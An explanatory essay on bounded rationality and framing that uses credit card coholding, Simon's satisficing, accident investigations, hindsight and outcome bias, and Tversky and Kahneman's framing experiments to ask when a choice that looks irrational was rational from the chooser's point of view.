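# Bounded rationality and framing: how to judge whether a choice that looks irrational was rational from where the person stood

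## The question and the standards it needs

Bounded rationality is the rational behaviour possible for people with limited information and a limited capacity to work things out. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, introduced the term in the 1950s in opposition to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all the options and always finds the best one. Framing is a related subject, because people choose according to their own picture of a problem. From about 1980, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that changing the wording of a problem can change that picture and therefore the choice. In both subjects, a person can break a rule that an observer thinks every rational chooser must follow, even though the choice made sense to that person. The question is when breaking the rule shows that the person was irrational.

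Many people owe money on a credit card while keeping savings that could pay it off. The interest rates make this look foolish. In August 2026 the average rate on US card accounts that incurred interest was 22.36 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit*, and bank deposits earn far less. VoxEU's *Why households with low-interest savings hold expensive debt* gives a simple example. A consumer has $2,000 of savings at 1 per cent and a $2,000 overdraft at 10 per cent, on an overdraft line of $5,000. Using the savings to clear the overdraft would save the consumer $180 a year. The consumer would still have $5,000 available, but all of it would be overdraft, instead of $2,000 of savings and $3,000 of unused overdraft.

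Keeping savings while carrying credit card debt can look reasonable to the person doing it. *Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses payment diaries to trace what the savings were for. In 2019, 42 per cent of the consumers in its sample carried at least $100 of card debt and held at least $100 in liquid assets. On average, these people owed almost $6,400 and held $5,400. They also had $4,171 a month in bills and everyday purchases, and more than 80 per cent of their bills by value were paid from bank accounts and could not be put on a credit card. Someone who used all their savings to pay down the card would have had trouble paying the rent.

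A second reason to keep savings while carrying card debt, seen from where the person stands, is that cash in the bank is safer than an unused credit limit. Druedahl and Jørgensen (2018), in *Precautionary borrowing and the credit card debt puzzle*, model the US rule behind this, under which a card lender can refuse new borrowing at any time but cannot demand immediate repayment of existing debt. People seem to think this way. Gorbachev and Luengo-Prado (2019), in *The Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, found that people who hold both savings and card debt perceive the risk of losing access to credit very differently from people who hold only savings.

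These reasons do not cover everyone. *The Coholding Puzzle* (Gathergood and Olafsson, 2024) uses daily bank records from Iceland, where overdrafts cost about 12 per cent, deposits earn almost nothing, and people can pay by card from either account. The need to keep cash for bills explains much less there. Job loss, illness and falls in income did not set off coholding either. It was associated with a habit of putting certain kinds of spending, such as gambling, alcohol and fuel, on the overdrawn account, though the data do not establish that the habit was the cause. The median spell lasted ten days, so most people lost little. A prudent household and one that divides its spending between accounts in an odd way can have the same two balances on the same day, so an observer cannot tell them apart from the balances alone.

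### The person's view and the observer's

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1980) define a decision frame as the decision maker's "conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies" involved in a particular choice. Acts are the options, outcomes are what may follow from them, and contingencies are the chances that link the two. For the cardholder, the acts are paying off the debt and holding on to the cash, the outcomes include interest charges and a missed rent payment, and the contingencies include the chance that the lender closes the account to new borrowing. A frame can leave things out, and it can contain things an observer has not thought of.

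A choice is locally rational when it is sensible given the person's own goals, information, attention and frame at the time. The term comes from research on accidents. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook use it for rationality "defined locally from the point of view of the people in a situation", which they contrast with conformity to outside models, policies or procedures. The National Energy Board, a Canadian regulator, says in its guidance *Local Rationality* that people do what makes sense to them given their focus of attention, their goals and the resources they believe they have. Woods and Cook state that behaviour can be rational in this sense and still be erroneous.

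Global rationality is Simon's name for the ideal of choosing the best of all available options with full information and unlimited calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he aimed to replace it with "a kind of rational behavior" that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms have. He was changing the standard as well as describing people who fall short of the old one. An outside standard is any rule of rational choice that an observer applies, whether or not the person could have followed it.

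### Expected utility

The outside standard that economists and philosophers most often apply is expected utility. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols, a gamble P that gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ has the value

V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ),

where u is the value, or utility, that the person places on the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has a small example, a coin toss that loses €10 or wins €20. If each euro is worth one unit of utility, the toss is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. Refusing it is worth 0, so the person should accept. With a two-thirds chance of losing, the value drops to 0 and there is nothing to choose between playing and refusing.

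The utilities measure what each outcome is worth to the person choosing. Suppose the €10 is the person's fare home, and losing it would count as −30. The toss now has an expected utility of ½ × (−30) + ½ × 20 = −5, so refusing it is rational. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions, utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities represent preferences the person already has, so the person doesn't need to calculate them to choose rationally.

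A single choice is therefore rarely enough to show that someone was irrational. Taking the coin toss and refusing it are both consistent with expected utility. To find a violation, an observer generally needs either several choices that no single set of utilities can fit, or a choice that is worse than another available one whatever happens.

### Four conditions, from the most disputed to the least

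In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman list four substantive conditions behind expected utility theory and rank them by how compelling they are as rules for rational choice.

Cancellation is the lowest of the standards. It requires the chooser to ignore any circumstance in which the options give the same result. Someone who prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Paris should prefer "Rome if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing" to "Paris if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing".

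Transitivity requires, for example, that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefer tea to juice. The usual argument for it is the "money pump". A person whose preferences run in a circle will pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with the original drink and less money. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people can change their minds over time without being inconsistent, and an animal may sensibly reverse its ranking when the food now on offer gives information about what will be available next.

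Dominance is a simpler standard. It requires a person to choose one option over another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. For example, if two raffle tickets have the same price and the second wins on all of the first one's numbers plus one more, a person who buys one should choose the second.

The highest standard is invariance, also called extensionality, which means that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. A customer who pays cash when a shop advertises a $3 discount for cash should also pay cash when the shop instead advertises a $3 surcharge for cards, if the cash and card prices are the same in both cases.

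Ranking cancellation lowest would have surprised an earlier generation. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) defended a version of cancellation that he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy it without knowing who would win. Savage thought that people accepted hardly any other principle outside logic so readily.

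The French economist Maurice Allais had already found choices that break it, and Tversky and Kahneman's 1980 report includes a compact version. When people could have a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, most took the sure $30. When another group could have a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, most went for the $45. But the second pair is only the first with every probability divided by four. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero. A preference for the sure $30 means

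u(30) > 0.8 · u(45),

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 · u(30) > 0.20 · u(45),

which is the reverse of the majority's second choice. No set of utilities fits both. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg added a different kind of case, in which people prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones.

Many theorists concluded from these choices that the rule was at fault. They built theories without cancellation, and a few gave up transitivity too. Tversky and Kahneman argue that dominance and invariance can't be dropped in the same way, because people violate both, yet no acceptable theory of rational choice can do without either. Their argument depends on the claim that invariance is beyond dispute, which nobody tested for a long time because theorists had, in Tversky and Kahneman's words, "tacitly assumed" it. Savage builds the assumption into his definitions, before his first axiom.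 He treats an act as only a list of its consequences in each state of the world, so two acts with the same list are the same act, however they are described.

Under Tversky and Kahneman's principle of invariance, if a person would see two descriptions as the same problem on reflection, the descriptions should lead to the same choice even when the person has not reflected. This standard relies on the person's own judgment of whether the problems are the same, but it is demanding because their choices must match a conclusion they may never have reached.

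### Three questions that are easy to mix up

Questions about choice can be descriptive (how people choose), normative (how they ideally should choose) or prescriptive (what advice would help people as they are). The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Psychologists study how children and adults actually add. The standard for a correct sum comes from the axioms of arithmetic and is the same for both groups. A good lesson plan differs between the groups, and it would not simply present the axioms.

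The same statement can answer more than one of these questions. Savage noted that his axioms could be used as a prediction of behaviour, which he thought crude, or as a test of consistency. He wanted them for the second purpose, "to police my own decisions for consistency". A person who breaks an axiom refutes the prediction but not the test, and whether failing the test matters needs a separate argument. Correct information can also have little effect as advice. Gathergood and Olafsson cite a field experiment by Batista, Mao and Sussman (2023) in which telling bank customers what it cost them to hold savings and debt together did not significantly change how they repaid.

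### Small worlds

Savage also limited his standard to problems in which everything relevant is known. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, these three choices have six possible consequences, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five good eggs lost. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) draws the same boundary between small worlds, where the structure of the situation is fully known, and large worlds, where the person cannot anticipate everything that might matter.

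To treat life as a single decision problem, a person would have to choose one policy now that covers every contingency until death. Savage called this idea "utterly ridiculous" and thought nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess this way. People have to narrow a problem before they can use the theory. Savage could offer no general rule for doing so and left it to judgement and experience.

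Savage derives a smaller world from a larger one by ignoring some distinctions between states. Which distinctions are ignored can determine whether a choice is judged rational. If the debt in the VoxEU example were on a credit card, with the same figures, the lender could refuse new borrowing but could not demand early repayment of the existing debt.

| | Lender keeps the limit open | Lender refuses new borrowing |
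|---|---|---|
| Keep savings and debt | $5,000 within reach, at $180 a year | $2,000 within reach, at $180 a year |
| Pay off the debt | $5,000 within reach | Nothing within reach |

An observer who ignores the difference between the two columns considers only the first, where paying off dominates. A cardholder who considers both is paying $180 a year for a kind of insurance. That may be too much, but dominance no longer settles whether the choice was rational. Almost any choice can be made to look sensible by adding states, so the extra state must be one that the person had in mind and had some reason to take seriously. Gorbachev and Luengo-Prado have evidence of this for American cardholders, but nobody has yet produced it for the Icelanders who put their fuel on the overdraft.

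### The checks, in order

A fair judgement of such a choice takes nine checks, and any of them can change the verdict.

1. Reconstruct the choice as the person saw it. The observer may have been judging a problem that the person never faced.
2. Measure whether the description alone changes the choice. If it does not, there is no framing effect to explain.
3. Check that the two descriptions say the same thing. People may learn something from a speaker's choice of words, and a different choice is then a response to information.
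4. Decide whether a description can supply a reason. If it sometimes can, the fault may lie with invariance, at least in its strictest form.
5. Look at the person's choices together. This check can turn an acquittal into a conviction, because choices that are sensible singly may combine into a dominated result.
6. Count the cost of thinking. A shortcut with slightly worse results may be the best use of limited time and attention.
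7. Ask the person to reconsider. It is easier to call a choice a mistake when the person abandons it on seeing the conflict.
8. Measure what the departure costs. Ten days of overdraft interest and a lost pension may break the same rule, but they do not deserve the same concern.
9. Separate mistakes from preferences. The same behaviour can fit either, in which case the verdict has to stay open until there is evidence of some other kind.

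## Reconstructing the choice as the person saw it

The parts of Simon's 1955 model of choice make a good list of questions to ask when reconstructing a past decision. The model is rough, since psychologists at the time knew little about how people reach decisions and Simon had to rely on common experience, evidence he described as casual.

### The parts of a choice

The model begins with all the options open to a person, a set that Simon calls A. For someone selling a house, A might include accepting today's offer, waiting for a better one, renovating, renting the house out and holding an auction. Å is the subset of A that the person considers. If an auction never occurred to the seller, it is in A but not in Å. An observer can fairly ask why the seller didn't think of it, but that is a separate question from whether the seller chose well among the options they considered.

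S is the set of possible outcomes, and V(s) is the payoff, the value the person places on outcome s. For each option a, Sₐ is the set of outcomes that might follow, given what the person knows. A seller who knows the market can narrow the outcomes of waiting to a small range of prices, while a newcomer may have to treat almost any price as possible. Sometimes the person also knows the probability Pₐ(s) of each outcome.

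To maximise expected utility, a person needs all of these in full. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people could do, or did, the necessary calculations in choices of any complexity. He suggested several simplifications that people often seem to use.

One simplification is to let the payoff take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, which for Simon's seller, at 1950s prices, is $15,000 for the house. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then both count as satisfactory, though any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that sellers often can't compare the two, because offers arrive one after another and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. He added that two values can also be a good enough approximation when extra money matters less and less to the person.

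A two-valued payoff makes the search much easier. The person first picks out a set S′ of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all lie within it (Sₐ ⊆ S′). Examining the options one at a time and taking the first that passes is called satisficing. It saves effort because the person needs to investigate only the options that look promising and can stop on finding a good one. The rule is also cautious because, taken literally, it rejects any option with even one unsatisfactory possible outcome, however unlikely.

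Satisficing also works for goals that have no common measure. Simon's example is a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. To maximise, the person would have to put all four on a single scale, but a satisficer can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets them all. An observer who uses the choice to calculate how much salary a better climate is worth to the person may be crediting them with a judgement they never made.

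Aspiration levels can change during the search. Simon proposed, as what he called a vague principle, that they rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find. This helps ensure that the search ends, because a seller who receives only low offers will come to accept a lower price. People can also respond to failure by looking for new options and so widening Å, the set they consider. Simon noticed this when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones. An experimenter who recorded only their final answers wouldn't have known which problem they were trying to solve.

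Simon used chess to show how much work these simplifications can save. A player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, considers the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils the plan. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. When he tried the method on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Two positions are little evidence, but *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) cites studies of expert players, by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and by Simon's own laboratory, which found that the experts seldom considered as many as 100 branches before they moved.

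In a 1953 draft of his paper, Simon described an attacking chess player who saves effort by studying only one part of the board. This is often reasonable, because what happens on one side of the board is only loosely connected to what happens on the other. But the opponent can exploit it by attacking on the side the player ignored.

### A house sale with numbers

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out how a seller with full information about future offers should set the lowest price to accept each day. To see how this differs from satisficing, suppose a seller receives one offer a day for three days. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000, whatever the earlier offers were. The seller can't return to a refused offer and must take the third if they refuse the first two.

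The solution starts from the last day. In thousands of dollars, the third offer is worth 150 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above 150. Half of all offers are above 150, and those average 175. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect

½ × 175 + ½ × 150 = 162.5.

That is what the seller gives up by selling on the first day, so the first day's acceptance price is 162.5. The chance of an offer above it is 0.375, and such offers average 181.25. The expected price for the whole sale is

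0.375 × 181.25 + 0.625 × 162.5 ≈ 169.5.

Simon's general result has the same form. On any day, the best acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to get if they refuse and then follow the best strategy from there.

A satisficer doesn't do this calculation. With a fixed aspiration level of 150, the seller takes the first offer of at least 150, or the third offer if neither of the first two reaches 150. The expected price is ½ × 175 + ½ × 162.5 = 168.75, only about $800 less than the best possible expected price. If the level is fixed at 190 instead, only one offer in ten is good enough, and the seller has an 81 per cent chance of having to take whatever comes on the third day. A seller who starts at 190 and comes down to 170 on the second day recovers part of the loss in expected price.

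| Seller's rule | Lowest price accepted on day 1 | Lowest price accepted on day 2 | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | Any | Any | 150.0 |
| Optimal | 162.5 | 150 | 169.5 |
| Fixed aspiration of 150 | 150 | 150 | 168.75 |
| Fixed aspiration of 190 | 190 | 190 | 158.55 |
| Aspiration falls from 190 to 170 | 190 | 170 | 163.95 |

To find the optimal prices, the seller has to know the probability of every possible offer on every remaining day. Few people selling a house know anything like this. Simon's satisficer starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price until an acceptable offer arrives, without calculating any probabilities.

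The optimal prices are also optimal only for the market the seller had in mind. Suppose the market has weakened and offers now run from 80 to 180. A seller who still uses 162.5 and 150 can expect 145.9, while one with a fixed aspiration of 150 can expect 147.9. But satisficing doesn't in itself protect the seller. One who holds out for 190 in this market never gets it and ends up with the third offer, worth 130 on average. Whether satisficing was sensible depends heavily on where the aspiration level came from and whether the seller changed it in response to what happened.

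The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Simon's description of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". He did not present satisficing as a superior method. Whether it could still be the best use of limited capacity depends on how much time and effort thinking takes.

### The level from which a choice is judged

Suppose the seller with an aspiration level of 190 refuses 185 on the first day. The refusal was correct given that level. The level itself may have been reasonable given what this seller knew of the market, for example if a neighbour had just sold a similar house for 195. Someone who knew the true probabilities would call the refusal a mistake, since the optimal seller accepts anything above 162.5, and a person who knew the next two offers might disagree with all of these verdicts.

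Simon called such a series a hierarchy of models and insisted that anyone who judges a choice should say which level they are judging it from. How a person should act given their limits is a different question from how they could acquire greater abilities, and so act in a way that looks more rational from what he called "the mountain-top of a more complete model". The higher levels are still useful because, Simon wrote, finding out which of two procedures is better usually requires a broader standard that covers both, as the expected prices in the table do for the different selling rules. But it is a mistake to move up a level without noticing and then blame the person for not reasoning at that level.

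In his 1976 paper, Simon drew a related distinction between judging what a person chose and judging how they chose it. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

Simon's example of substantive rationality is finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. The prices, the contents of the foods and the requirements determine the correct answer, regardless of how the shopper thinks. His other example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route through a number of cities. A shortest route exists, but with many cities there are far too many routes to check. Simon thought it pointless to recommend a solution that nobody could find with an acceptable amount of computing. He wanted a theory of efficient ways to find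 good routes instead.

A choice can fail the substantive standard while the procedural verdict stays open. Simon describes experiments in which people see a sequence of two symbols and have to predict the next one. The sequence is random, with 70 per cent X's and 30 per cent O's. Someone who always predicts X will be right 70 per cent of the time. Almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and end up predicting X about 70 per cent of the time, so their success rate is

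0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

By the substantive standard, this is a plain loss. The procedural verdict depends on what the people believed. Looking for a pattern makes sense if there may be one, as there is in many sequences outside a laboratory, but not for someone who knows and accepts that the order is random. The observer therefore can't judge from the success rate alone, and has to find out what the experimenter told the people and whether they believed it.

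### Decisions that ended in accidents

Accident investigators have to work out why a decision that ended badly seemed right to the person who made it. Woods and Cook, who base their idea of local rationality on Simon's work, group what an investigator has to find out under knowledge, mindset and goals.

Knowledge includes what the person knew and what came to mind at the time. People often know a fact but fail to think of it when they need it, and recognise its importance afterwards. Mindset is where the person's attention was and how it moved as events unfolded. Goals often conflict. For example, an anaesthetist who finds a hint of a problem before an operation wants to protect the patient, which favours more tests. But tests cost money, carry their own risks, delay the surgeon and may reveal nothing.

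Woods and Cook illustrate the method with the crash of an Air Ontario jet at Dryden, Canada. The plane could carry all the waiting passengers or enough fuel for the whole trip, but not both. The captain decided to leave some passengers behind and fly direct. The company overruled him, so he took the passengers and less fuel, and stopped at Dryden for more. Freezing rain had begun there. The plane's auxiliary power unit was out of order and the airport had no equipment for restarting jet engines, so the crew had to keep an engine running. Safety rules prohibited de-icing with an engine running. After several delays the captain tried to take off, and the plane crashed because of ice on its wings.

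The investigators worked out how things had looked from the cockpit and found that the captain had no good options, though people had at first blamed him for being reckless. If he stayed at Dryden, he would strand a full plane, disrupt the schedule, cost the company money and perhaps face sanctions. In Simon's terms, the company had removed the best option from A, the set of available options, before he got there, and each remaining option had an outcome he could regard as unsatisfactory. This explains the pressure to leave, but it doesn't show that leaving was sensible. That also depends on how much ice the captain thought was on the wings and what he thought it would do, because the schedule couldn't justify a take-off that he expected to end in a crash.

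Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, gives a procedure for this reconstruction. The investigator first sets out what happened in the language people in that line of work use, and divides a long sequence into episodes. For each episode, the investigator establishes what the equipment was doing and what information was present, and then what the people were trying to do, what they knew and what they were attending to. The investigator brings in psychological terms, such as loss of awareness, only at the end, and must tie each one to particular evidence in the record.

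Dekker separates data that were available from data that people could have observed in practice. In 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after an unintended left turn. The manufacturer listed the signs of the turn that the cockpit instruments would have shown, including moving heading indicators and, if the crew had selected it, a curved path on the map display. The list shows that the information was available, but it doesn't show that a crew busy with other tasks would have noticed it, or explain why this crew didn't.

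The official investigators also attributed some of the crew's errors to haste. Their evidence included the captain's request to keep the speed up in the descent and, ten minutes later, the first officer's remark that they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the investigators took such remarks, each with its own context, from more than half an hour of flying and put them together to fit a story about hurrying. The crew may still have been hurrying, but someone who knows the ending can easily choose evidence to match it, whether their reconstruction is sympathetic or hostile.

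### What knowing the result does to the judge

An observer usually knows how things turned out, but the person who made the choice did not. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff tested how this knowledge affects people's judgements. Students read about 150 words on a real but unfamiliar event, such as the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. The other four groups read the same description plus a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened. The stated outcome was different for each group, so three of the four were given a false one.

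Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. The false endings had similar effects. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome a 38.4 per cent chance, compared with 21.3 per cent among those who didn't know the result. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

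The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the description said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for those who had read no ending and 4.11 for those who had read that the Gurkhas won. An accident investigator searching a record for the warning that mattered also knows the outcome, and may judge the importance of facts by it in the same way.

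It can be reasonable to raise the probability of an event after learning that it happened. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas. On hearing that the Gurkhas have won another, the judge has good reason to put their chances above one half in future. The mistake is to think that one would have expected the result beforehand. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They overestimated what they would have known. In a third, people overestimated what others had known. This overestimation is the kind of hindsight bias that matters when judging someone else's choice.

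FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications of this work and one successful one. Seda and colleagues (2025), who ran one of the failed replications, concluded that the original work had low replicability. Chen and colleagues (2021), who ran the successful one, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias. The exact effect sizes in the 1975 paper therefore deserve little weight, but Chen's larger replication supports the effect in the second experiment, which is the closest to an investigator's task.

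A judge who gets every probability right may still be unfair if they judge a choice by its result. Suppose a seller uses the optimal prices from the example, refuses 160 on the first day and 140 on the second, and has to take 110 on the third. A neighbour with a fixed aspiration of 150 accepts 160 on the first day and looks much wiser. But the first seller's rule is slightly better on average, and the neighbour got more only through luck.

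In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people make this mistake. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a painful heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between.

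The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Many students remembered their first answer and repeated it, so just under half of the pairs received equal ratings. When the ratings differed, the case with the good result usually got the higher rating.

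Baron and Hershey had stated the probabilities in each case, so the students learned nothing more from the result about what the doctor had known. A judge who knows only that a decision led to disaster can reasonably suspect that the decision was bad. But once the judge knows everything the decider knew, the outcome is no longer evidence about the quality of the decision, and outcome bias is the tendency to count it anyway.

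Twenty students are a small sample, but this finding has held up better. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. Woods and Cook cite a study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) in which anaesthesiologists reviewed descriptions of identical care with different outcomes. They rated the care as substandard when the patient did badly and as up to standard when no harm followed.

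Woods and Cook also describe how knowing the result distorts each part of a reconstruction. Reviewers assume that people had in mind every fact they knew, that they noticed all the information present, and that the goal that turned out to matter most was obviously the most important one beforehand. Warning reviewers helps little, since the bias persisted in the experiments Woods and Cook review even when people were told to guard against it. A better safeguard is to follow the example of Fischhoff's first group by cutting the file off at the moment of the choice, giving it to someone who doesn't know what happened, and asking what that person expects and would do.

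### What would count against a reconstruction

Dekker states the principle of local rationality as a necessity: what people do makes sense to them at the time because "it has to, otherwise they would not do it". If that is true by definition, it cannot help us tell a sensible decision from a foolish one. An air-traffic safety guide, *Principle 2. Local Rationality*, has a more careful version, which holds only "in most cases".

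Satisficing has the same weakness. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) note in *Simon's bounded rationality* that its meaning depends so much on context that it may be unclear what behaviour would refute it. An observer who can choose a seller's aspiration level afterwards can explain any sale or refusal. If a seller refuses 180 on Monday and accepts 120 on Tuesday, the observer can say that the aspiration level was above 180 on Monday and fell to 120 or less overnight.

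The remedy is to establish the person's goals, beliefs and aspiration level from evidence other than the choice in question. Suppose the seller told an agent on Sunday that any offer above 150 would do, and on Monday refused 170. Unless something happened in between, the refusal conflicts with the seller's own standard. Simon's principle is that aspirations should fall when acceptable offers are hard to find, so a seller who demands more after each poor offer doesn't fit the model. The test can be quite strict when there are many choices to examine. Giarlotta and Petralia report that for many models of bounded rationality, the share of possible choice patterns that a model can explain shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows.

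Dekker asks for an account that others can check against the record and, if it is wrong, disprove. What people said and did before the outcome is the best evidence for such an account. A crew member who warned a colleague about ice can't later claim not to have known about it. Later statements are weaker evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that decision makers may have a motive to deceive their evaluators, and even honest people misremember what they knew once they learn the result.

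Investigators can also look for what Woods and Cook call fixation, in which a person forms a view that fits the early evidence and keeps it over time despite signs that could have led them to reconsider. Both the persistence and the signs are required, which separates fixation from simple ignorance. The verdict can also change partway through an event, because a belief that was reasonable at two o'clock may no longer be reasonable at three, after several instruments have contradicted it.

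Fixation still doesn't prove that someone was careless. In some problems the early signs point strongly to a wrong answer and the later, weaker ones to the right answer, so a method that usually works will mislead a competent person. Woods and Cook also report that it usually takes someone with a fresh view to break a fixation. If a newcomer sees the problem at once, the signs were visible, but they may have been harder to see for someone who had spent an hour interpreting everything another way. The case against the person is stronger if others who had worked on the problem for the same hour did change their minds.

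Reconstructing a choice as the person saw it can show that the choice was irrational as well as that it was rational. Suppose a cardholder with both savings and card debt knew the two interest rates, wanted to pay as little interest as possible, had no bills that required cash and never doubted that the credit would remain available. Keeping the savings instead of paying off the debt was then irrational given the cardholder's own goals and beliefs.

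## Measuring whether the description alone changes the choice

A person's frame depends partly on their own habits and character and partly on how someone else described the problem. To measure the effect of the description, researchers give two groups the same options in different words and compare their choices. If the researchers assign the wordings at random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the wording.

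### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) introduced the best-known experiment of this kind, the disease problem, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read how many people each programme would save, while another group of 155 read how many would die.

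| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| "Die" | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If exactly 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so on that reading (which the next check examines) the sure option is the same in both rows. The gamble is the same too. Every option leaves 200 people alive on average, and under expected utility theory a person can rationally prefer either the certainty or the gamble. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, writes that "risk aversion is a taste, not an error". But under the theory, that taste shouldn't change with the wording, as it did here between the two groups. Tversky and Kahneman saw the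 same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar experiment that Tversky ran with McNeil, Pauker and Sox in 1982. People chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer after reading the outcomes for 100 patients given each treatment. Some read only how many patients were alive at each stage, and others read only how many had died.

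| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival wording:** alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| alive after five years | 34 | 22 |
| **Mortality wording:** dead by the end of treatment | 10 | 0 |
| dead within one year | 32 | 23 |
| dead within five years | 66 | 78 |

Of the 217 people who read the survival figures, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of the 336 who read the mortality figures. Either treatment can be sensible, since radiation is safer in the first year and surgery gives a better chance of surviving five years. Tversky and Kahneman think the mortality figures made radiation more attractive because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 per cent to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90 per cent to 100.

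Framing affected experienced physicians and business students with statistical training at least as much as it affected patients at a clinic. An observer therefore can't assume that an expert's choice was unaffected by framing, or that a layperson who was affected was unusually careless.

### A prize that only seems certain

Wording can also change how people picture the chances. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman added a two-stage game to the two choices between $30 and $45 that together break the cancellation rule. There is a 75 per cent chance that the game ends in the first stage and the player wins nothing. Otherwise the player reaches the second stage and gets either $30 for sure or an 80 per cent chance of $45, whichever they chose before the game started.

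The chance of winning $45 in this game is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and the chance of winning $30 is 0.25. The one-stage choice in the last row of the table below has the same chances.

| Choice | People asked | Preferred the $30 option |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for sure, or an 80% chance of $45 | 77 | 78% |
| The same choice, after a first stage that players have a 25% chance of surviving | 85 | 74% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 81 | 42% |

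A different group faced each choice, and one person in ten, picked at random beforehand, played for real money. In the two-stage game, people chose much as if the $30 were certain, although they had only a one-in-four chance of getting it. Tversky and Kahneman named this the pseudocertainty effect.

A player in the two-stage game can give a good reason for taking the $30, which is that the choice matters only if the player reaches the second stage, where the $30 is certain. This is the usual argument for cancellation. But someone who accepts it should also take the 25 per cent chance of $30 in the one-stage choice, because the prizes and the odds are the same. Any error would be in answering the two differently, and each person in the experiment answered only one.

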